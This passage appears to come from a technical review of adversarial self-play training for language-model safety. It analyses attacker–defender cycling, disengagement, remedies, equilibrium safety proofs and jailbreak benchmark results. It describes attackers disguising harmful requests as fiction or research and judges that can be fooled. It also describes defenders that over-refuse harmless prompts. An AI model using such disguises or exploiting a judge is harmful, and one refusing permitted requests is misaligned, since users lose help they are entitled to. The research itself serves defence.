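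Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original of PSRO's dozens of versions, and all the algorithms seemed likely to improve with more training. They had also predicted the winner before tuning every competitor themselves, so they published all the runs.

The study does not settle whether attacker and defender should share parameters. The three successful methods each trained one model for both players, while neural fictitious self-play and PSRO trained separate ones. But R-NaD and ESCHER also used one model and did worse, so sharing alone cannot explain the three methods' success. When attackers and defenders of language models cycle, the study more directly supports varying the strength of regularisation before blaming the training arrangement.

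### A slow defender against a fast attacker

A third remedy gives the two sides different learning speeds. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game adapts fast enough to always best-respond, while the defender takes small gradient steps. When the defender's probability of guarding A is below three quarters, the attacker strikes A and the defender raises that probability by 3η. When it is above three quarters, the attacker strikes B and the defender lowers it by η. With η = 0.01, the probability soon enters the range from 0.74 to 0.78 and stays there, and no attacker can earn more than 0.78.

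The attacker never settles and keeps switching between always striking A and always striking B. If the defender learns faster instead, the attacker's probability of striking A stays near a quarter and the defender keeps switching between targets. A developer who stopped training then would release a defender that always guards one target and could lose 1 or 3 per round, depending on the target. Only the slow learner becomes hard to exploit, because its fast opponent keeps finding the best response to its current strategy, and each small step the slow learner takes reduces its worst-case loss.

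Daskalakis and colleagues proved a version of this for zero-sum games with many states. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its rewards, but not the opponent's actions, and learns by an ordinary policy-gradient method. Write L(x) for the slow player's loss against a best-responding opponent when it uses strategy x. After enough rounds of training, the theorem guarantees that

average of L(x) over training − lowest possible L ≤ ε

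The number of rounds needed grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε and of the size of the game. Although the payoff is not convex in either player's strategy, the proof works because, against a fixed opponent, a strategy that small changes cannot improve is also close to the best one overall. This holds in these games as long as the players' starting positions cover the states that matter.

The guarantee applies only to the average loss over the run, so a strategy drawn at random from training will probably be good, but the final one might not be. It covers only the slow player, although a second run with the speeds swapped would cover the other. It also assumes that each policy is a table of probabilities, not a neural network. In the theorem, the slow learning rate scales as ε^10.5 and the fast one as ε^6, so an error of 0.1 would need a ratio of about 30,000 to 1, ignoring constants.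 Daskalakis and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise these figures.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, used the theorem to design a defence in which the defender learns more slowly than the attacker. The attacker controls another agent in the defender's environment, possibly only part of the time. In one version, the attacker computes a complete best response before each gradient step by the defender. In the other, both take gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger. For both versions, Liu and colleagues proved that the defender's average worst-case loss approaches the lowest achievable level. The proof again applies to policies stored as tables of probabilities and to the average over training.

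In tests on rock-paper-scissors, the learner did not become hard to exploit when both players took gradient steps or when both played best responses, whether they updated simultaneously or in turn. A learner that took gradient steps against a best-responding opponent reached an exploitability close to zero. In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game in which the exact best response is easy to compute, the defender trained against exact best responses improved fastest and ended up least exploitable. Defenders trained against a sufficiently fast attacker came close to it.

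The hardest test was RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between many-legged robots. Liu and colleagues froze the trained defenders and trained new attackers against them. The new attackers scored lower against the two-speed defender than against defenders from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious play. This held whether the attacker had full control of its robot or controlled it for 70 or 30 per cent of the time. The new attackers only approximated a best response.

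La Malfa and colleagues made the defender learn faster than the attacker, but their ratio of three to one is far too small for the theorem to apply in either direction. If learning speed still matters as it does in these games, their choice favours the attacker's robustness over the defender's. In the Go experiments of Tseng and colleagues, the victim trained until it beat the latest adversary almost every time, which is closer to alternating best responses than to a slow defender.

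### An intrusion game and a robust classifier

Hammar and Stadler's *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) is an early example of separate attacker and defender policies learning together. Their game takes place on an abstract network of four computers, one of them the attacker's. Each turn, the attacker either inspects a computer or attacks it, and the defender either strengthens a defence or improves detection. The attacker wins by reaching the computer that holds the data, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker first.

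When one side followed a fixed script, the other quickly learned a stable and mostly predictable strategy. When both sides learned, the outcome depended on the network. In two scenarios with strong initial defences, the attacker's win rate steadied after about 1,000 of 10,000 rounds of training, and both sides learned to randomise. In a third scenario, with weak defences, the win rate swung up and down by increasing amounts.

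The growing swings resemble the outward spiral of simultaneous gradient steps, and both policies did update after every round. Hammar and Stadler had tried to prevent this by drawing opponents from a pool of earlier policies, but this was not enough. They made little or no use of the other two remedies. They list a single learning rate, and their entropy bonus had a weight of 0.001, at least 50 times smaller than the best range in the study by Rudolph and colleagues. A larger bonus would have been easy to test, though it might not have stopped the swings, since the games and rewards differ.

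The two stable scenarios also warrant some caution, because Hammar and Stadler judged convergence by the attacker's win rate against the defender it was training with and did not train a new attacker against the final defender.

Adversarial training of classifiers can cycle for a different reason, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell apart two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1. The strong measurement averages 2 times the label, the weak one averages 0.5 times the label, and each has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can shift each measurement by up to 1.

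If the classifier gives the weak measurement a positive weight, the attacker shifts the measurement against the label, and its average becomes −0.5 times the label. Retraining on this data makes the weight negative. The attacker then reverses the shift, the average becomes 1.5 times the label, and retraining makes the weight positive again. The strong measurement is too informative for the attacker to reverse, so its weight stays positive. At equilibrium, the classifier ignores the weak measurement, and the attacker shifts it just enough to make it useless.

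| Weight on the weak measurement | Accuracy on the attack used in training, % | Accuracy on the best attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96 | 56 |
| Negative | 87 | 59 |
| Zero (equilibrium) | 84 | 84 |

The classifier that does best in training is the worst one to release. Fully retraining a classifier on each new attack keeps the cycle going. If the classifier instead takes small gradient steps while the attacker best-responds, its weight on the weak measurement moves towards zero and stays close to it.

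## How one side's dominance stops both from learning

Cycling continues only while each side's better strategies get better results than its worse ones. If one side wins nearly every contest, good and bad strategies get the same result, and both sides can stop improving. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs call this disengagement.

A win rate can also be lopsided because the rules favour one role, as in hidden-move Hex, where the first player has a plan that always wins. Or one side may be ahead because it has an easier task, more training or a larger model. In noughts and crosses, perfect players always draw, so the value of the game favours neither side. But if both players choose squares at random, the first player wins about 58 per cent of games and the second wins 29 per cent.

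### When every contest has the same result

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, ran into the problem with tests that were too easy. He was evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons and swaps that put a list of numbers in order. He scored each network on a random sample of lists, but after a few generations nearly all the networks sorted most of the lists, so the scores barely distinguished better networks from worse ones. The best network he found this way for sorting 16 numbers used 65 comparisons, while the shortest known network used 60.

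Hillis then evolved the tests as well, as a second population called "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list its opponent failed to sort. The best network now used 61 comparisons. Hillis thought the improvement came partly from harder tests and partly because the changing tests stopped the networks from all settling on the same imperfect design. The runs with parasites could also go on for longer.

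Tests that adapt can become too hard. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on competing populations, defines disengagement as the point at which one population outperforms the other so completely that scores no longer distinguish between individuals. Ordinary selection can make this more likely. When the "parasites", which serve as the tests, beat their opponents, the "hosts", almost every time, only the few parasites that still sometimes lose show which hosts are better. Those parasites also have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring and disappear.

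Cartlidge studied this in the numbers game. Each individual is a string of 100 binary digits, initially all 0, and the string with more 1s wins a contest. Two populations of 25, hosts and parasites, evolve against each other, and every individual plays five random opponents per generation. A mutated host digit is equally likely to become a 1 or a 0. A mutated parasite digit has a 75 or 90 per cent chance of becoming a 1, so the parasites improve more easily.

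In a typical run at 75 per cent, the hosts and parasites both came close to 100 ones within 150 generations. They then disengaged, briefly at first and later for about 250 generations. With nothing to select for, mutation pulled the hosts back to about 50 ones and the parasites to about 75, so the winning parasites also lost much of their skill. At 90 per cent, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered.

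After disengagement, a learning opponent can be worse for training than one that doesn't learn. When Cartlidge replaced the parasites with new random strings each generation, the hosts averaged about 60 ones, more than they had while disengaged. Hosts that stayed engaged with evolving parasites reached about 90.

Losing the learning signal would not by itself make a neural network forget, because the network does not mutate, but other parts of training may still change it. Self-RedTeam, for example, has a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original version. If the contest supplied no signal, that penalty could gradually undo earlier gains.

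### Comparing groups of eight attempts

MAGIC and many other methods train language models by comparing several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, each scoring 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight win or all eight lose, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

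If one side wins each attempt independently with probability p, the chance that all eight outcomes are identical is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The next table gives this chance at several win rates, along with the smallest group that has at least a 50% chance of containing both wins and losses.

| Stronger side's win rate, % | Groups of eight with identical outcomes, % | Attempts needed for an even chance of a mixed group |
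|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 75 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 90 | 43.0 | 7 |
| 95 | 66.3 | 14 |
| 99 | 92.3 | 69 |
| 99.9 | 99.2 | 693 |

When one side wins 99 per cent of the time, about 77 in every thousand groups of eight attempts carry any learning signal, compared with 992 in an even contest. This affects both sides, because the attacker learns as little from eight successful attacks as the defender does from eight failed defences.

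The remaining signal is also easily corrupted by judging errors. In about 97 per cent of the mixed groups, a single outcome differs from the other seven, and it counts seven times as much as each of them. If one side always wins but the judge gets one result in a hundred wrong, that side will appear to win 99 per cent of the time, and every loss recorded for it will be an error.

Training can also lack a learning signal when the overall win rate is even. If half of the prompts always defeat the defender and the other half never do, the attacker wins 50 per cent of the time, but the replies in each prompt's group all have the same outcome. Developers should therefore count the groups that contain both wins and losses instead of relying on the overall win rate.

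The final MAGIC attacker succeeded 9 per cent of the time against the defender it had trained with. If every attack had that chance and rewards depended only on success, about 69 per cent of MAGIC's groups of four would have identical rewards. The real share may be lower, because the rewards also depend on whether the defender was right to refuse. The ARLAS attacker succeeded 37 per cent of the time, so on the same assumptions only 2.5 per cent of groups of eight would have identical rewards.

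### Finding the cause of a lopsided result

The two populations in the numbers game do equally well if both reach 100 ones, so the rules favour neither. The parasites pull ahead because their mutations are more helpful, and once they win every contest, both sides disengage. In a more complicated game, an experimenter would need several tests to tell whether one side's advantage came from the rules or from its mutations.

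Suppose an attacker wins 99 per cent of contests. The experimenter can freeze it and train a new defender against it with much more compute. If the best possible defender against this attacker would still lose 97 per cent of contests, the attacker can guarantee a 97 per cent win rate, and the rules of the game explain nearly all of its dominance. If the new defender loses only 60 per cent, the old defender was playing badly. The attacker's win rate under optimal play could still be above 60 per cent, because a different attacker might do better against the new defender.

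A new defender's failure to improve is harder to interpret, because it may have had no signal to learn from. Starting the defender against weaker attackers makes the test more reliable.

To check whether unequal resources caused one side's dominance, the experimenter can repeat the training and give the losing side the larger model, more updates or more data. If that side now wins, the difference in resources probably caused the original result. If the same role still dominates, either the rules favour it or its task is easier to learn.

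To test for disengagement, the experimenter can weaken the winning side until the losing side wins some contests, continue training, and then restore the winning side to full strength. If the losing side then does better than before and keeps improving, it probably lacked a learning signal before. A control run with the same extra training but no weakening would show whether it only needed more time.

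### Rewarding the stronger side for losing sometimes

Cartlidge's remedy, reduced virulence, is named after the severity of natural infections. The myxoma virus killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits when it first spread in Australia, but milder strains later became common because rabbits that live longer can spread the virus for longer. Cartlidge similarly rewards the stronger population most for winning often but not always.

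Let x be an individual's number of wins divided by the highest number in its population that generation. Its reward is

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

This is highest when x equals λ, which Cartlidge sets between 0.5 and 1. The table compares three settings:

| Wins as a share of the best score | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

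At λ = 1, more wins always bring a higher reward, as in ordinary training. At λ = 0.75, a parasite earns the highest reward with three quarters as many wins as the top scorer, and at λ = 0.5 the top scorer gets no reward. At these lower values, parasites that sometimes lose can leave the most offspring, so the hosts keep meeting opponents that distinguish better hosts from worse ones.

In the typical runs, setting λ to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged throughout, whether parasite mutations favoured 1s by 75 or 90 per cent. Cartlidge then ran 50 simulations for each of many combinations of mutation rate, selection pressure and parasite advantage. As the advantage grew, the populations spent more generations disengaged and a lower λ helped more. An earlier remedy, the "phantom parasite", which slightly reduces the reward for a perfect score, worked better than ordinary selection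 but less well than λ = 0.75 or 0.5 when the advantage was large.

Reduced virulence has to begin before the populations disengage. When Cartlidge changed λ afterwards, the populations took just as long to engage again. This is because when every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them, so they all receive the same reward whatever the value of λ.

Reducing competitive pressure can also slow learning. Cartlidge tested this by having members of a single population play one another, so that neither side could dominate. Under the strongest pressure, λ = 1, individuals averaged 99.1 ones after 600 generations, compared with 94.8 at λ = 0.75 and 75.1 at λ = 0.5.

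One way to avoid this drawback is to adjust λ during training. Cartlidge tried two rules that lower λ when a population's scores become too similar and raise it when they are varied. In the single-population test, both rules averaged about 99 ones. Across the two-population simulations, the more cautious rule kept disengagement low, but the other did worse than a fixed λ of 0.75.

Cartlidge also evolved networks of 45 comparisons to sort lists of 13 numbers. With λ at 0.75 or 0.5, the networks sorted more lists than under ordinary selection, particularly in small populations. The two adjustable rules did about as well as these fixed settings. When opponents came from the whole population instead of nearby positions on a grid, the advantage of reduced virulence shrank as the populations grew. That fits the explanation, because large populations are less likely to contain only individuals with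 the same score.

These experiments used binary strings and sorting networks, so they only suggest what might help with language models. A developer could send each attack to the defender several times and give the highest reward to attacks that succeed in most attempts but not all. The defender would then see both wins and losses, but might never face the strongest attacks. For the final test, the developer would need a separate attacker rewarded in the ordinary way.

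### Even scores without good players

Cartlidge describes two other failures that can occur while scores remain even. One is overspecialisation, in which players become good at exploiting a particular opponent and lose more general skills. Tennis players facing slow opponents, for example, might learn to hit harder and harder and neglect accuracy, agility and stamina. Similarly, the attacker trained against a fixed defender in the Self-RedTeam experiments came to rely on one tactic.

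In a mediocre stable state, both sides settle into a pattern that gives them acceptable scores despite poor play. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who deliberately lose whenever they play black, so everyone wins half of their games without learning to play well. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who also tried to win as black could win more games. The pattern would last only if something prevented such players from appearing or spreading.

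Another of Cartlidge's games is a better example. A parasite tosses a coin weighted by its own string of heads and tails. If the coin lands heads, a host wins by matching enough of the parasite's heads, and if it lands tails, by matching enough of its tails. A host made only of heads always wins after heads and loses after tails. The aim is to evolve generalists that can sometimes win after either result.

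Cartlidge compared ordinary selection with λ = 0.5 and with resource sharing, which divides the point for beating an opponent among all the hosts that beat it. Sharing encourages variety, because a host earns more by beating opponents that few others can. The typical results were:

| Training | Hosts that evolved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | The whole population kept switching between heads and tails |
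| Resource sharing | Half specialised in heads and half in tails |
| λ = 0.5 | Generalists |
| Both | Two groups of specialists at first, then generalists |

With resource sharing alone, each host specialized in one result and won about half of its contests, but a parasite that always tossed the other result would beat it every time. The hosts covered both results only as a group. The same difficulty arises with PSRO and other methods whose solution is a mixture of policies, because one policy released alone may be easy to exploit. Diversity and a useful learning signal are therefore different, and training may need measures to protect both.

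### Old opponents and handicaps

Archives can supply contests that the losing side still has a chance of winning. In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, Rosin and Belew (1997) introduced a "hall of fame", which keeps good individuals from earlier generations as opponents for later ones. They tested it, along with a form of resource sharing and a method for choosing strong and varied opponents, on Nim (a game of taking objects from piles) and three-dimensional noughts and crosses.

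An archive mainly helps the side that is behind, which can learn from its mixed results against older, weaker opponents. The dominant side probably beats its old opponents as easily as its current ones. Cartlidge also points out that as the archive grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of the contests, until training resembles practice against a fixed set of tests. CoER limits this problem by reserving 40 per cent of its attacked training contests for the current attacker and defender.

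Olsson's *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* (2001) describes an algorithm that gives the weaker side more time. One population evolves against a frozen opponent population until it produces an individual that beats every current and archived opponent. That individual enters the archive, and the other population takes its turn. The side with the harder task therefore gets more generations, and admitting only unbeaten individuals keeps the archive smaller. But extra time helps only if the learner wins some contests or can try enough variations to find a winning one by chance.

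Unlike reduced virulence, handicaps change the outcomes of contests, so they can restore a learning signal after one side has started to win everything. When Tseng and colleagues trained their Go adversaries, they limited the victim's search at first and increased it as the adversary improved. For language models, a developer could allow the attacker fewer attempts or use an earlier version of the defender. MAGIC instead strengthened the weaker side by training the attacker on example attacks before the contest began.

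Skills learned against a handicapped opponent may not work against one at full strength. The two fresh Go adversaries, for example, usually beat the hardened victim at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096. The handicap therefore has to shrink during training, and the final test has to use opponents without one.

### Win rates by role in shared-policy self-play

Training one model in both roles gives the attacker and defender the same number of parameters and updates them at the same time, but it does not make their tasks equally hard. Even a perfect shared policy would lose every game as the second player in hidden-move Hex, and an attacker can still dominate a defender that uses the same weights.

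The separate running averages that Liu and colleagues used in SPIRAL correct for this. If R is the reward and b is one role's average in one game, the rule is:

new b = αb + (1 − α)R

advantage = R − b

The constant α, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the average changes.

Suppose one role wins 99 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The stronger role's average reward is 0.98, and the weaker role's is −0.98. Their shared average is zero, so subtracting it from each reward leaves almost every output from the stronger role with 1 and almost every output from the weaker role with −1. Subtracting each role's own average instead leaves the stronger role with only 0.02 for a routine win and −1.98 for a rare loss. The weaker role gets −0.02 for a routine loss and 1.98 for a rare win.

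Without this correction, the average reasoning-benchmark score of the model that stopped writing out its reasoning also fell, from 44 to 40 per cent. With the correction, the score rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the updates, which the separate averages reduce.

But separate averages do not make the outcomes of contests more varied. If one role wins with probability p, the variance of the advantage is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 in an even contest and 0.04 when that role wins 99 per cent of the time. When every output in a group has the same outcome, a running average keeps their advantages from all being exactly zero, but the outcomes still contain little information about which outputs were better.

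Liu and colleagues report that, against a copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier, the model won 52.3 per cent of games at step 16, 51.7 per cent at step 128 and 50.9 per cent at step 384. They take this as evidence that self-play kept the contest challenging. But these figures combine both roles, so an even average could hide one role's dominance, as in the coin-toss version of the two-target game.

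Their experiments also show that a one-sided start need not prevent learning. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a win rate of 0 per cent at step 16 but 37.5 per cent by step 128. It may have won occasional training games even when it won none in the test, or learned from draws, which score higher than losses.

Other tasks can also keep a shared model learning after one contest becomes lopsided. SPIRAL trains on three games, so if one becomes one-sided, the model can still learn from the other two. In Self-RedTeam, half of the seed prompts are harmless. If the defender resisted every harmful attack, it could still learn from its mistakes on harmless prompts. This learning might make it more willing to answer, and some attacks might start to work again.

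## Whether an equilibrium makes the defender safe

Even if training avoids cycling and disengagement and reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender isn't guaranteed to be safe. In the two-target game, the defender still loses 0.75 a round at equilibrium. *Chasing Moving Targets*, however, proves that a language-model defender at equilibrium would answer every prompt safely. The results differ because a language model can refuse, whereas the defender in the two-target game has no move that stops both strikes.

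### The safety theorem

The theorem applies to a simplified version of Self-RedTeam's game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge scores the reply. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for a safe reply, depending on how helpful it is. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward.

A defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. Suppose instead that it gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could then hold the defender's reward to −1 by sending only that prompt. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by changing its strategy, so its existing strategy must already hold the defender to −1. But the defender could then earn 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its own strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

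Similar reasoning gives a weaker guarantee near equilibrium. The defender can always refuse, so the value of the game to the defender is at least 0. If its one-sided exploitability is δ, its average reward is at least −δ even on the worst prompt. Some harmful requests have no safe reply that earns more than a refusal. The defender can reply harmfully to such a request at most a fraction δ of the time, because each harmful reply lowers its reward by 1 and no other reply makes up the loss. An exploitability of 0.05 would limit harmful replies to one in twenty, but an attacker who sent the same prompt 50 times could still have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

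The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. In Self-RedTeam's training, the defender's rate of harmless replies levelled off near 100 per cent. *Chasing Moving Targets* interprets this as a sign that training was approaching the safe equilibrium, but it shows only that the defenders resisted the attackers they had trained with. Between 21 and 54 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts still succeeded against the five finished defenders.

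### A correct judge and an available refusal

"Safe" in the theorem means the judge scores the reply as safe. If the judge wrongly scores a harmful reply as helpful, that reply gets a higher reward than a refusal, and the equilibrium defender may give it every time.

To test whether their results depended on one judge's mistakes, Self-RedTeam's developers replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard as the training judge for Qwen2.5-7B but kept WildGuard for testing. Eight of eleven safety measures improved further, and attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9 to 44.1 per cent. Three outside attack methods, with other models as judges, also succeeded less often after self-play, although the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn method, fell only from 88 to 80 per cent. These results make it unlikely that the defender merely learned to fool WildGuard, but they do not show that the judges are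 correct, because different judges can make the same mistakes.

The proof also requires that the defender can refuse any prompt and that a refusal never earns less than 0. Self-RedTeam's actual reward penalises refusals of harmless prompts. Such a refusal earns the reward for a safe reply minus the reward for refusing correctly, so its total is at least 0 only if the first reward is at least as large as the second. With MAGIC's weights of 1 and 0.5, the total is 0.5.

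The Self-RedTeam paper also interprets some of the training rewards as rules about which strategies each side may use. One rule forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. The paper claims that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the proof relies on a defender that always refuses, which this rule excludes. The proof would need another fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one. Such a defender would already achieve most of what the training is meant to achieve. The rules also restrict the attacker, so the guarantee covers only the attacks they allow.

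### Prompts the attacker never sends

At a Nash equilibrium, each side only has to respond well to what the other side actually does. For example, a game might have two prompts, a harmful request with no useful safe reply and a question about a medicine, where a careful answer earns 1 and a dangerous answer earns −1. The attacker always sends the harmful request, the defender refuses, and both earn 0.

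Now suppose the defender would answer the medicine question carefully half the time and dangerously the other half. The attacker would not gain by asking it, because the defender's average reward would still be 0. The defender would not gain by changing its policy, because the attacker never asks the question. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, yet half of the people who asked about the medicine would get a dangerous answer.

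The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt. If the defender randomises, as language models often do, the theorem guarantees only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Wen and colleagues make this criticism and base MAGIC on a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each prompt the attacker could send starts a subgame. The defender must give a best reply in every subgame, including those that follow prompts the attacker never sends, and the attacker must choose the best prompts against that defender.

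For any prompt, the best reply earns at least as much as a refusal, which earns at least 0. A defender that gives only best replies is therefore safe, because none of its replies earns less than 0. In the medicine example, it always answers carefully.

This argument does not use the attacker's payoff, so it also holds in general-sum games. But it makes the demanding assumption that the defender gives the best reply to every possible prompt, and such a defender is safe almost by definition. MAGIC's training cannot ensure that it does, because the defender learns only from prompts that the current attacker sends. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate one with alternating training.

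### Safe but useless

La Malfa and colleagues object that an equilibrium defender can be safe without being useful. The table shows the rewards of three defenders when the attacker sends either a harmful or a harmless request:

| Attacker sends | Refuse everything | Refuse only harmful requests | Answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 1 | 1 |

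If the attacker always sends the harmful request, the first two defenders both earn 0, and neither can do better. The attacker cannot push either of them below 0, so each forms a Nash equilibrium with this attacker, as does any mixture of the two. Because both earn the same reward, training would not push an always-refusing model towards the more useful strategy.

La Malfa and colleagues call the ideally helpful defender an oracle. They describe the two cases as the equilibria with the lowest and highest payoffs for the defender, but all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the defender the same payoff. The two defenders differ only in how they would treat harmless requests, which the attacker never sends.

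The always-refusing equilibrium depends on the absence of harmless prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were harmless, the oracle would earn 0.1 on average and the always-refusing defender would still earn 0. La Malfa and colleagues derive this equilibrium for attackers that stay close to a reference attacker, on whose prompts the defender never gains by answering. The equilibrium is also not subgame-perfect, because the best reply to a harmless request is to answer it.

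Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both take half of their seed prompts from harmless requests and penalise mistaken refusals. With MAGIC's weights, the defender's rewards are:

| Prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1.0, while one that refuses only the harmful half of the prompts averages 1.5. So if the defender can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

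Models can still come close to refusing everything in practice. Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that trains separate attacker and defender models in alternation. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of harmful prompts succeeded against the defender on each of seven safety tests, but it answered only 11.2 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

### Why it matters who moves first

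If the defender in the two-target game could see which target the attacker was about to strike, it would guard that target, and the value of the game would fall from 0.75 to 0. This policy is a best response to every attacker, so the defender would never have a reason to change it and no cycle would develop.

A language model defender also sees the attack before it replies. If it could learn the best reply to each prompt separately, those replies would remain the best whichever prompts the attacker sent, and the defender would not need to keep adapting.

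A real model uses the same limited set of weights for every prompt, so learning to refuse one disguise can change how it responds to another. In the extreme case, the defender cannot distinguish the two strikes and has to guard the same target against both, which restores the original game, with its cycle and its value of 0.75.

Disguised intent can cause cycling even if the defender has unlimited capacity. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and any request can be presented as help with fiction or with research. The harmless requests are split evenly between fiction and research. Answering a harmless request earns 1, answering a harmful one earns −1, and refusing earns 0. If all the attackers choose fiction, two thirds of the fiction requests are harmful. The defender does best to refuse fiction and answer research, so the attackers switch to research and the defender has to reverse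 its policy.

An even split between the two disguises would stop the cycle. Half of the requests in each category would then be harmful, so answering and refusing would both earn 0 on average. A defender that answers everything would be at equilibrium, even though half of its answers would do harm. This is consistent with the safety theorem, because the theorem assumes that the prompt and reply alone determine whether the reply is harmful, while here the harm also depends on a purpose the defender cannot see.

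### AdvGame's swapped rewards

Paulus and colleagues released their method, AdvGame, in December 2025 and presented it at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The table uses possible scores for three replies to a harmful request to show why they avoid a zero-sum reward:

| Defender's reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score if zero-sum | Attacker's score in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
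| Safe and informative | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A zero-sum attacker gets the same score when the defender produces gibberish as when it complies with a harmful request, so the attacker can settle for whichever is easier to provoke. Paulus and colleagues expect this to leave training far from equilibrium and produce a defender that is not robust. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or evades a harmless one.

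The reward also discourages blanket refusal. Paulus and colleagues use "deflection" for a reply that engages with the subject of a harmful request and offers safe, related information. The judge's instructions give a plain refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10 and an excellent deflection 8 to 10. A defender that always refuses would therefore score lower than one that deflects well, even on harmful requests.

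Each round of training begins with a seed request, which the attacker rewrites in two ways. The judge checks whether each version keeps the original meaning, and a version that fails cannot win. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version, and the judge chooses the better one. The judge then compares the attacker's two versions using only the better reply to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender.

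Both models learn from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write w for the output the judge preferred and l for the one it rejected. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is its original version, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Reducing the loss makes w more likely relative to l than it was in the original model. The constant β, set to 0.1, determines how strongly training penalises moving away from the original model.

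### A unique equilibrium for an ideal defender

The penalty makes it possible to prove that the game has only one equilibrium. For each prompt x, the defender maximises

average of R(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where R(y) is the reward implied by the judge's preferences for reply y. Only one policy does this:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(R(y)/β)

This policy does not depend on how often the attacker sends x. Once the defender's policy is known, the attacker's problem has the same form and also a single solution. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the two solutions form a unique Nash equilibrium. The defender gives its best reply to every prompt, so there is no second equilibrium in which it always refuses, like the one La Malfa and colleagues describe.

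However, the penalty weakens the safety guarantee. The factor e^(R/β) is never zero, so any harmful reply the original model might give keeps some probability. Suppose the original model complies with a disguised request 70 per cent of the time. If the judge rates a safe reply above a harmful one in 73 per cent of comparisons, the two rewards differ by 1, and the equilibrium defender complies about 0.01 per cent of the time. If it does so in only 55 per cent of comparisons, the rewards differ by 0.2, and the defender still complies 24 per cent of the time.

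The uniqueness proof also assumes that the defender has information it lacks in practice. The reward depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, but the real defender sees only the attacker's version and, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, has to infer both. If the same text can come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each. The conflict from the fiction and research example then returns, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the defender can set its reply to each prompt independently, which a neural network cannot do.

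### How AdvGame performed

The next table compares the original models with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, as tested by Paulus and colleagues. All figures are percentages. The first seven rows give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame |
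|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
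| WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest, harmless | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

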